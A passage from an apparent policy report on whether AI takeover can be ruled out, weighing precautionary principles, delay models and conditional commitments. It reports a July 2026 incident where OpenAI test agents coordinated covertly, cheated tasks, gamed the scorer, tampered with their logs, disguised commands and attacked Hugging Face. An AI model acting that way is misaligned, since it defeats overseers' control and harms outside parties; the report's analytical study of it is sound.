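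Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other companies go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He also acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

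One published figure does allow a rough check. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If a fraction f of the work gains nothing from AI and the rest goes 12 times as fast, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires

1/(f + (1 − f)/12) = 1.9, so f ≈ 48%

Either about half of the work gains nothing from AI, or the employees overestimated their productivity. Overestimation probably explains a good part of the gap, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report in May and criticised its use of a staff survey for this reason, among others. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

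Full automation of AI research is further away than a doubling of its pace. METR found that people still direct the research at Anthropic and that most of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all of its researchers. METR has also tried to compare AI agents with people on a research task, shortening the training time of a small language model that volunteers had already made extremely fast to train. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the training time by about 1% and 1.5%, and two others made no real progress. Newer models might do better, but these results don't suggest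 that AI could already run a research laboratory alone.

A doubled pace makes safety claims go out of date sooner, though it doesn't mean that a takeover is near. If tests show that a model is a year of ordinary progress away from some dangerous ability, and progress then runs at 1.9 times the old rate, the margin lasts a little over six months. Estimates of the speed-up have also kept rising. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report, and later at about 1.7. In the filing, Anthropic admitted that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

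### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some AI agents escaped from a test that OpenAI was running with ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. The three published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account (Fortune, 2026).

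METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated an attack lasting several days through an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the investigation that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days working on ways to trick the automatic scorer into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

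Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked. Some gave up their own chance of completing a task to run experiments that helped the others. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent had disguised one command as another, although these attempts seemed to be small trials and were fairly easy to spot.

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can keep up a joint project for days without human direction, break out of a test environment and enter a real company's systems. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this, because much of what the agents achieved depended on sharing discoveries. The incident is also evidence about their conduct, since people had told them to attack certain software, but not Hugging Face. Cheating, concealment and attacking an outsider were all useful for getting a good score.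 Carlsmith and others have long argued that an AI system might seek power for a similar reason, as a means to some other goal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had also documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, invented results or did things their users had not wanted.

The July incident still falls far short of a takeover. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a good score, not lasting control over anyone. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and after the incident OpenAI could still pause the training of its models for two weeks. They mostly tried to fool a scoring program, and they left so many messages that in six days three people could reconstruct much of what happened. A takeover that began this way would need agents to do four things that none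 of them did in July: hide from human investigators, keep running after people became suspicious, bring later models over to their side, and eventually gain enough power outside the company that nobody could remove them.

An inability argument relies on tests that people can run safely, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The conditions of the test may be partly to blame for the attack, since the agents' task was to exploit software, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for its released products at the time would have prevented it. Even if that is true, developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere.

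OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is an improvement, but good behaviour in tests guarantees less than it seems to. If a model never misbehaves in n independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a thousand clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million tasks. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests, all resembling real use.

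### Present systems

A takeover by the AI systems of late 2026 looks very unlikely. They are unreliable at long and messy work, people still direct the research that improves them, and their developers can switch off the computers they run on. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research with its July 2026 models as low, and METR agreed after seeing the private evidence. METR's agreement carries some weight because it had rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May. OpenAI believes that its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm from Astra enough to release it, and calls Astra its most aligned model so far. Outsiders have begun to examine other developers too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

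But we can't say that a takeover is ruled out until we put a number on "low". Suppose we are 99% sure that present systems lack some essential ability, and that if we are wrong, the chance of a takeover is one in a thousand. Then the overall risk is at least one in 100,000, which is ten times one in a million. Also, now that Astra can break into well-protected systems, its safety depends partly on how it behaves and on how well people restrict and monitor it, and tests of ability can't establish either.

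### Future systems

Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so an inability argument about future AI has to rest on a forecast. If the 50% time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months from 12 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, around the start of 2029. Naam's data suggest that AI will take longer to reach that level on real work. Neither forecast is reliable enough to show that AI will still lack the necessary abilities in ten years, and developers are trying to build systems that have most of them. If progress stopped, test results for present systems would stay valid for longer, but one would first have to show that it had stopped.

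Testing each new model before release would help, but it can't rule out harm from models that haven't been released yet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and METR's study of Anthropic included three internal models more capable than any the company had released.

Better tests would also do little to prevent a gradual handover of control. People delegate more to AI systems as the systems become more capable, so a model could contribute to the handover by doing its job well. Anthropic warned investors that, as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes" until people find them difficult to understand and control.

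## Choosing a rule for action when the risk cannot be excluded

Nobody can currently show, by physics, by examining possible routes to takeover or by testing AI models, that future AI systems have less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking over. How people should respond depends on the rule they use for deciding under uncertainty, and sensible rules can lead to opposite decisions.

Suppose a government must either allow a powerful new AI system or block it permanently. The government values a world where the system works well at 100, a world without the system at 60, and a takeover at 0. It puts the chance of a takeover at 5% if it allows the system.

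- A government that maximises expected value allows the system, because 0.95 × 100 = 95, which is more than 60. It would hold the system back only if the chance of a takeover were above 40%.
- A government that compares only the worst outcomes holds the system back, because 60 is better than 0. Philosophers call this rule maximin, because it maximises the minimum.
- A government that accepts no catastrophic risk above one in a million also holds the system back, but it would change its mind if somebody proved that the risk was lower.

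Officials who agreed on every fact could still disagree about what to do, so the claim that an AI takeover cannot be ruled out does not determine a policy without a rule for deciding how to act.

Maximin looks strange here because it ignores a 95% chance of a much better world. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case so much weight. One is ambiguity aversion, which says that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The estimates in *AI Survival Stories* ran from one in ten thousand to about 66%. A government that acted on the highest figure would expect only 34 from allowing the system, so it would hold the system back. The other reason is risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known, so it would remain a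 reason for caution even after better forecasts had removed the first.

### Four versions of the precautionary principle

In 1991 the ambassador of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, told climate negotiators that his country could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." A year later, governments adopted the Rio Declaration. Under its Principle 15, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective ways of preventing serious or irreversible harm to the environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats this as a standard example of a precautionary principle.

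This is the weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, a government can't use scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing, but it may still reject a measure that costs too much or wouldn't work. The Rio Declaration concerns the environment, but an AI takeover would otherwise fit its conditions well, because takeover is irreversible almost by definition and scientists disagree about how likely it is. The weak form is therefore a reply to people who say that the future of AI is too uncertain to worry about, though a government could comply with it by paying for a little safety research.

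Under the strong form, anyone who wants to do something that might be harmful must first prove it is safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) gives examples from international law. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not proceed if people don't fully understand their potential harm. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless. But in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

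No developer could currently give such a proof for AI much more capable than today's. Even a lenient version, which required developers to show only that the risk was below one in a million, would stop them. In practice, the strong form would therefore ban more powerful AI until somebody found a much better safety argument. A ban might be the right policy, but the strong form leads to it without any comparison of its advantages and disadvantages.

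The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a middle way in 2006, which he called the Core Precautionary Principle. He recommends maximin, but only under conditions that he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end unacceptably badly.
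- The feared outcomes are realistic, and not just conceivable.

Future AI plausibly meets three of these conditions. Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands, most people would find a takeover unacceptable, and AI agents have already escaped from a test and attacked a company. Whether people care little about the gains they would give up depends on the precaution. They would lose little from three more months of testing, but abandoning advanced AI might deprive them of cures for diseases that will otherwise kill them. So Gardiner's principle can support the testing without supporting a ban. A ban also wouldn't guarantee safety, because a world without advanced AI could still suffer a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic.

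*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner has not captured what people mean by precaution. It offers several precautionary practices from navigation, which it claims match our intuitions better, and argues that no one can rank such practices from weak to strong. If that is right, we should ask which precautionary practices suit AI rather than how strong a principle AI requires.

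The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes. Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators may insist on a large margin of safety against a potentially catastrophic risk to which nobody can assign probabilities, but they should choose the least costly way of achieving it. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of the threat. That seems right for future systems if a takeover would be a catastrophe, though, as Bales pointed out, some forms of disempowerment might not be.

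Any such rule needs a minimum level of risk, or it would apply to every far-fetched danger. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes a difficulty with setting that minimum. The paper discusses whether AI systems can suffer, but the problem is the same for a takeover. Suppose that precautions start when a risk passes 1%. If our best estimate is 2%, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way, we don't know whether to start. One option is to increase precautions gradually with the risk, so that a mistake about whether it has passed the threshold matters less.

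### A duty under international law?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because of the threat of human extinction. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Precaution began as a principle of environmental law, but it has spread to public health and is now a general principle of international law.
2. The possible threat from AI is serious, irreversible and scientifically uncertain, so the principle applies.
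3. Human rights treaties require states to protect life. This covers threats that come from private companies or from no human at all, and threats that start in one country and harm people in another.
4. The threat doesn't have to be certain or imminent. In a 2022 case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.
5. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and pass laws to reduce it, for example by licensing and supervising developers.

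The cases cited for the third and fourth steps support them well. The first step is more doubtful. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. In 2011 an international tribunal saw a trend towards wider recognition, but the case was about seabed mining. When the Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach, it was also discussing environmental damage.

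Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on experts' alarm to show that the threat is serious enough. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence that the concern is credible, but a court could learn little from it about the size of the risk.

Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves most of the policy open. The paper does not specify what the regulations should contain, and human rights law binds companies only through the states that regulate them. The right to life also supports using AI, since UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and contain epidemics. A court that accepted the whole argument could order a government to act on the risk, but would still have to decide how much action to require.

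### Does precaution forbid itself?

Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle threatens to be "paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". If nobody may act without proof of safety, nobody may ban AI either, because a ban could also lead to disaster. It might block an AI that would have helped to stop a pandemic, or drive development into secret programmes that take fewer precautions. No government could prove that the chance of such a disaster is below one in a million.

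Defenders of the strong form can reply that only new activities need to be proven safe, so a ban is the default. But people are already using AI, and familiarity does not make the present state of the world safe.

A better reply is that the party causing a danger may hold most of the information about it. The judge Christopher Weeramantry argued in a 1995 case about nuclear tests that this makes it logical to reverse the burden of proof. His argument applies well to AI. Outsiders couldn't check much of METR's work on Anthropic because the company had removed so much of the evidence. This is a good reason to make developers test their systems and share the results, but we would still have to decide what to do if they shared everything and the risk remained unclear.

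One can also keep the strong form from forbidding everything by comparing the dangers of acting with those of not acting. That is sensible, but it replaces the demand for proof with a comparison of costs and benefits that includes an extra margin for safety.

### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that precaution lets absurdly small risks control our lives. Suppose that an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for ten dollars and threatens to kill 10<sup>20</sup> people by magic if she refuses. She thinks the chance that he can do this is one in 10<sup>15</sup>. If she refuses, the expected number of deaths is

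10<sup>−15</sup> × 10<sup>20</sup> = 100,000

so it seems that she should pay. If she still hesitates, he can name a bigger number. The name Pascal's mugging comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

Some arguments about AI have the same form. If humanity's future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> people, lowering the chance of losing that future by one in ten billion would save a million lives in expectation. Almost any expense would then seem worthwhile, however weak the evidence.

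One way to resist the mugger is to hold that his threat becomes less credible as the number he names grows. If his credibility falls at least as fast as the number rises, he gains nothing by naming a bigger one. This argument works less well for AI, because our estimates of the size of humanity's future don't rely on a stranger's word.

Another rule is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a trillion. But a one-in-a-million risk might consist of a million separate ways for things to go wrong, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance. Someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole risk. The cut-off therefore has to apply to the total probability, and any particular number will look arbitrary.

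For AI, the simplest reply is that many people don't think the risk is tiny. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 5% can favour precautions for the same reasons people buy smoke alarms.

But the case for a precaution depends on how much it lowers the risk, which can be tiny even if the risk is large. A large research programme might reduce a 5% risk by a tenth, while a protest by one person might reduce it by one part in a trillion. The objection also succeeds against anyone who reasons that a takeover is barely possible but would be so bad that any sacrifice to prevent it is justified. Vallati's argument avoids the objection only if it relies on more than the bare possibility of a takeover.

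### What people would give up

The most practical objection to precaution is that it delays or prevents the benefits of AI. The law professor John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits are certain and substantial, whereas experts disagree about whether there is any existential risk. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration requires measures to be cost-effective but doesn't require their benefits to exceed their costs. The distinction is real, but a cost-effective measure is only the cheapest way to reach a goal, so we still have to decide how much risk to remove.

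Vermeer's study for RAND did not rule out extinction, but in Scientific American he opposes shutting AI down. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they care a great deal. He thinks they shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid a possible but highly uncertain catastrophe. In effect, he denies that AI meets Gardiner's condition about gains. He still supports safety research, which would also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

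Vermeer's argument works best against a permanent shutdown. If people stopped for two years and then continued, they would lose only the benefits they missed because of the delay. The fact that people care about the benefits doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the risk. Also, he was considering extinction, which is much harder for an AI system to cause than a takeover.

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), published in the science magazine Nautilus, takes the opposite view. The lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy want companies to prove that their AI products are safe before releasing them, and call for an immediate pause. They argue that to control a superintelligent system, people would have to explain and predict its choices, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. Nobody can do this reliably even for today's systems.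 Because so much is at stake, they consider merely probabilistic confidence unacceptable.

This standard is too high. Physicists had only probabilistic confidence that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, and doctors have only probabilistic confidence that any vaccine is. Hunt and Yampolskiy also believe that the problem of controlling self-improving AI has no solution. If they are right, no company could provide the proof, and their pause would never end. A more workable standard would require companies to show that the risk was below an agreed limit. Hunt and Yampolskiy add that "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence", and much of their disagreement with Vermeer is about whether that is true.

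Precaution can also take attention away from other problems. After reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers for *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) concluded that stories of AI escaping control can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They want regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how companies and governments use AI now, including the power of the largest technology firms. Some measures serve both purposes, as Vermeer says of safety research, but a regulator with a small staff has to choose among those that serve only one.

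### When does a delay pay?

The following calculation, which is this report's own, shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of a takeover to be worthwhile.

Let a good outcome today be worth 1 and a takeover 0, and let p be the chance of a takeover if people go ahead now. The expected value of going ahead is then 1 − p. Suppose that each year of delay costs a share d of the outcome's value, and that a delay of n years lowers the risk by c. The expected value of waiting is

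(1 − p + c) × (1 − d)<sup>n</sup>

This is more than 1 − p only if

c > (1 − p) × [(1 − d)<sup>−n</sup> − 1]

For a delay of two years, the risk has to fall by more than the following number of percentage points:

| Risk of takeover without delay (p) | d = 2% a year | d = 0.1% a year | d = 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 0.1% | No cut is enough | No cut is enough | 0.020 |

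If the risk is 5% and each year of delay loses 2% of the value at stake, the work done during a two-year delay would have to remove nearly four-fifths of the risk to make the delay worthwhile. If each year loses only 0.1%, removing about a twenty-fifth of the risk would be enough. If the risk is 0.1% and each year loses 2%, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

In general, a delay can be worthwhile only if p is greater than 1 − (1 − d)<sup>n</sup>. If the risk were one in a million, a two-year delay could be worthwhile only if each year reduced the outcome's value by less than 0.00005%. So failing to show that a takeover is less likely than one in a million is, by itself, a poor reason for a delay that would significantly reduce that value.

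The calculation simplifies by treating a takeover as a total loss. If life after a takeover were worth half as much as a good outcome, then at p = 5% and d = 2% the risk would have to fall by 8 percentage points to justify the delay, which is impossible because it starts at 5%. The formula also uses expected value, so someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk. Finally, it ignores the possibility that waiting could make matters worse, for example by letting a less careful developer get ahead.

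### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines what is lost by waiting to build superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and points out that about 170,000 of them die every day.

The average person has about 40 years left, which corresponds to a chance of dying of 1/40, or 2.5%, each year. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing, so that everyone's chance of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, then building it at once, as opposed to never, increases life expectancy when

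(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait for AI to become safer. On Bostrom's assumptions, nearly everything of value comes after success, so d is close to the yearly chance of dying before it arrives, about 2.5%. Waiting pays for as long as the risk from AI falls faster than this cost accumulates. In his simplest model, the best delay in years is

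t = (1/r) × ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

where p is the initial risk, m<sub>0</sub> is the death rate now (1/40), m<sub>1</sub> is the death rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the formula gives a negative number, people should not wait at all. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. If the risk starts at 5%, people should go ahead at once. If it starts at 20%, they should wait about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, about nine years.

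Bostrom also considers reasons to wait longer. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so extra centuries probably count for less than the years people already expect. Accounting for this makes the best delays somewhat longer. If a treatment for ageing seemed likely to arrive without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer. Less powerful AI built for medical research might provide some of the same cures as superintelligence, with less risk of a takeover.

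Delay also harms some people more than others. Someone with a few months to live would almost certainly miss the benefits if they came a year later, while a healthy 20-year-old has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying in that year. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours moving faster.

Hunt and Yampolskiy compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. But surgery risks only the life of the person who consents to it, while an AI takeover would also affect people who would rather wait and everyone born later.

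Counting future generations changes d enormously. If a good future would last a billion years, one year is about a billionth of it, so a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about two in a billion. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this perspective. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he notes that the new paper leaves this perspective out, and that it matters for deciding what would be best overall. Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

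Delay has a small downside even for people who care about the distant future, because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year and that safe superintelligence would remove them. Then d is about 0.1%. If safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, waiting is no longer worthwhile once that risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

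Much of the dispute about delay is therefore about whose interests count. With the same estimate of the risk, someone who counts only people now alive might use a d of 2.5%, while someone who also counts all future generations might use 0.1% or far less.

### Waiting in order to learn

A delay can be useful even if nobody makes the AI system safer in the meantime, because people may learn whether it is dangerous. This matters most when a mistake would be irreversible. A government can still go ahead after waiting a year, but it can't undo a loss of control. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

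Take the government that values a good outcome at 100, a world without the system at 60, and a takeover at 0. Suppose that its 5% estimate comes from a 10% chance that the system has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed system would take over half the time. A year of testing would reveal the flaw. If the government goes ahead now, it can expect 95. If it tests first and rejects a flawed system, it can expect

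0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96

minus the cost of the delay. So testing pays if a year's delay costs less than about 1%. If developers could also repair the flaw within the year, the government could expect 100 before the cost of delay, and testing would pay at any cost below 5%. But if it would go ahead whatever the tests showed, the year would be wasted.

Real tests are less conclusive. Bostrom models a series of tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass five such tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time. The tests can expose a system with a very high risk, but they can hardly distinguish these two. They still improve the decision in his model, because people go ahead sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. He therefore recommends adjusting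 the timing in response to evidence rather than fixing a date in advance.

The timing of the wait matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, and then to slow as they solve the easier problems. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. Researchers might learn much less from a year of waiting now, because they would be studying weaker systems.

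This plan assumes that people can control the finished system while they study it. A pause before release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If a system could take over from inside the laboratory, the pause would have to come before people built it, when they would know less about it.

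## Which precautions fit the uncertainty

People have to choose precautions against an AI takeover while they still disagree about whether one is possible. If it is, a weak precaution could cost humanity its future. If it isn't, a drastic one gives up benefits for nothing. Five questions help to compare concrete measures:

- What does the measure protect against?
- What would it cost if a takeover had never been possible?
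- Can people reverse it?
- What triggers it?
- What evidence would end it?

The last two are easy to neglect. Without an agreed trigger, people can argue about a precaution until it is too late to use, and without an agreed end it may become permanent by default. These are the answers, from the mildest measures to the most severe:

| Measure | Protects against | Cost if a takeover was never possible | Reversible? | Trigger | Evidence that ends it |
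|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, better tests, incident reporting | Takeover, ordinary accidents and misuse | Small, and better products repay part of it | Yes | None needed | None needed |
| Pandemic surveillance and other resilience | Disasters from any source, as long as people can still respond | Small, because disasters happen without AI too | Yes | None needed | None needed |
| Safeguards and pauses tied to capability thresholds | Dangerous abilities that tests reveal in time | Little, unless a model reaches the threshold | Yes, sometimes too easily | A test result or an incident | Adequate safeguards, or proof that the ability is missing |
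| Outside checks and legal duties | Careless or dishonest developers | Moderate: paperwork, delays and an advantage for large firms | Yes, by changing the law | A capable model, before or after release | For each model, passing the checks |
| Slower development | Abilities that grow faster than safeguards | Months or years of lost benefits | Partly, because lost time and lost leads don't come back | A much more capable model, or rapid progress | Strong evidence of safety, or the end of a fixed period |
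| A ban on superintelligence or on autonomous general AI | Takeover by systems that nobody can control | Possibly very large | In principle | Supporters think the time has come | Scientific agreement on safety, and public support |

### Measures that help either way

In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted test environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released repaired versions, which protect people from human criminals as well as from AI agents, so the work was worth doing even if no AI system could ever take over.

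Much safety research is useful whether or not AI could threaten humanity. For example, a company that employs an AI agent wants it to report its mistakes honestly in either case. The research could also speed up a gradual handover of control by making AI more reliable. But companies already delegate a lot to systems that nobody understands well, so giving up the research wouldn't prevent the handover and would make it more dangerous.

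Incident reporting is also cheap, but it currently works badly. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that AI companies have reported incidents to Brussels, but that her officials still lack an overall picture. They have learned of some cases from the press. She adds that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the attack on Hugging Face in July, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

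Estimating how often agents misbehave requires a nearly complete count. If companies notice and report only a third of the cases, the true rate is three times the reported one. Heavy penalties for every reported incident could make the count less complete by giving companies a reason not to look. Aviation regulators in the United States addressed this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake through a confidential system.

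Pandemic surveillance would help with the route to extinction that RAND could neither confirm nor rule out, an engineered disease. Laboratories can test sewage for new viruses, for example, and so detect an outbreak before hospitals notice it. Suppose that infections double every three days. Detecting the outbreak 15 days earlier means that when the response begins, the number of people infected is smaller by a factor of

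2<sup>15/3</sup> = 32

This holds whether the virus came from an AI system, a terrorist or a bat. Governments and companies can prepare for other disasters in a similar way, by keeping offline backups and training staff to run hospitals and power grids without AI. Such staff would also make it easier to take back tasks from AI systems.

### Resilience or restriction?

Resilience is the ability to limit the damage from a disaster and recover from it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that it should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

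1. AI changes the world when people use it, and not when researchers invent it.
2. People adopt new technologies slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity made little difference to measured productivity, because factories first had to change their layout and the way they organised work.
3. People are slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make users and regulators careful.
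4. So institutions will have time to adapt. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading may have contributed, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.
5. Governments should therefore reduce uncertainty and build resilience. Drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

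The fifth step is plausible. Suppose that only companies with a costly licence may develop advanced AI. Smaller companies can't afford one, so more people come to depend on the same few models from the largest companies. A flaw in one of these models then affects hospitals, banks and governments at the same time. Fewer independent researchers can study the models, too. If a takeover was never possible, the licences have created new dangers without any benefit.

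Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, and they don't put probabilities on the alternatives. Precautions are mostly for outcomes much worse than the median. Someone could agree that AI will probably resemble electricity and still want protection in case it doesn't.

Resilience also depends on people keeping enough control to recover. In the flash crash of 2010, share prices regained most of their losses within minutes, and regulators had years afterwards to write new rules, because people still controlled the exchanges. They would lose that control in a takeover, so resilience can't do much after one. It can keep an accident from growing into a takeover, for instance by preserving ways to cut an AI system off from power or networks.

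The Hugging Face attack also poses a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so that faster progress in the laboratory matters less. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories offered no protection. But the attack did little lasting harm, roughly as one would expect if AI were a normal technology with security problems.

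Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the next such attack could be much worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, and his company sells AI. Even so, such a botnet would be a hard test of resilience, because people would need many of the hijacked computers to organise the recovery.

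Governments can build resilience and restrict AI at the same time, so the dispute is about whether to add restrictions. The case for a restriction is strongest when it would do little harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

### Commitments that depend on what AI can do

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if a particular thing happens, for example to add safeguards if a model passes a test for a dangerous ability. People who disagree about takeover can both accept it without settling their argument first. Suppose a company promises to pause if a certain trigger is reached, and the pause would cost $10 billion. A sceptic who thinks there is a 2% chance of reaching the trigger expects the promise to cost $200 million. A pessimist who puts the chance at 80% expects it to cost $8 billion, but also expects to need the pause.

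Conditional commitments are a good response to uncertainty, provided that people notice when a model reaches the threshold that triggers them and then do what they promised. It is already hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold, but Anthropic and OpenAI have sensibly treated doubt about this as a reason to add safeguards.

Keeping the promise may be harder. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reason for this exception is that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones end up with the most powerful systems. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the exception applies when people most need the promise.

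The company that makes a voluntary promise also interprets it, decides whether it has met the conditions, and can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive. In a stronger version, several companies would commit together, an outsider would decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the promise would be legally binding.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop or delay some training in 2026, though mostly in response to incidents and not because of a promise. By early December, the situation was as follows:

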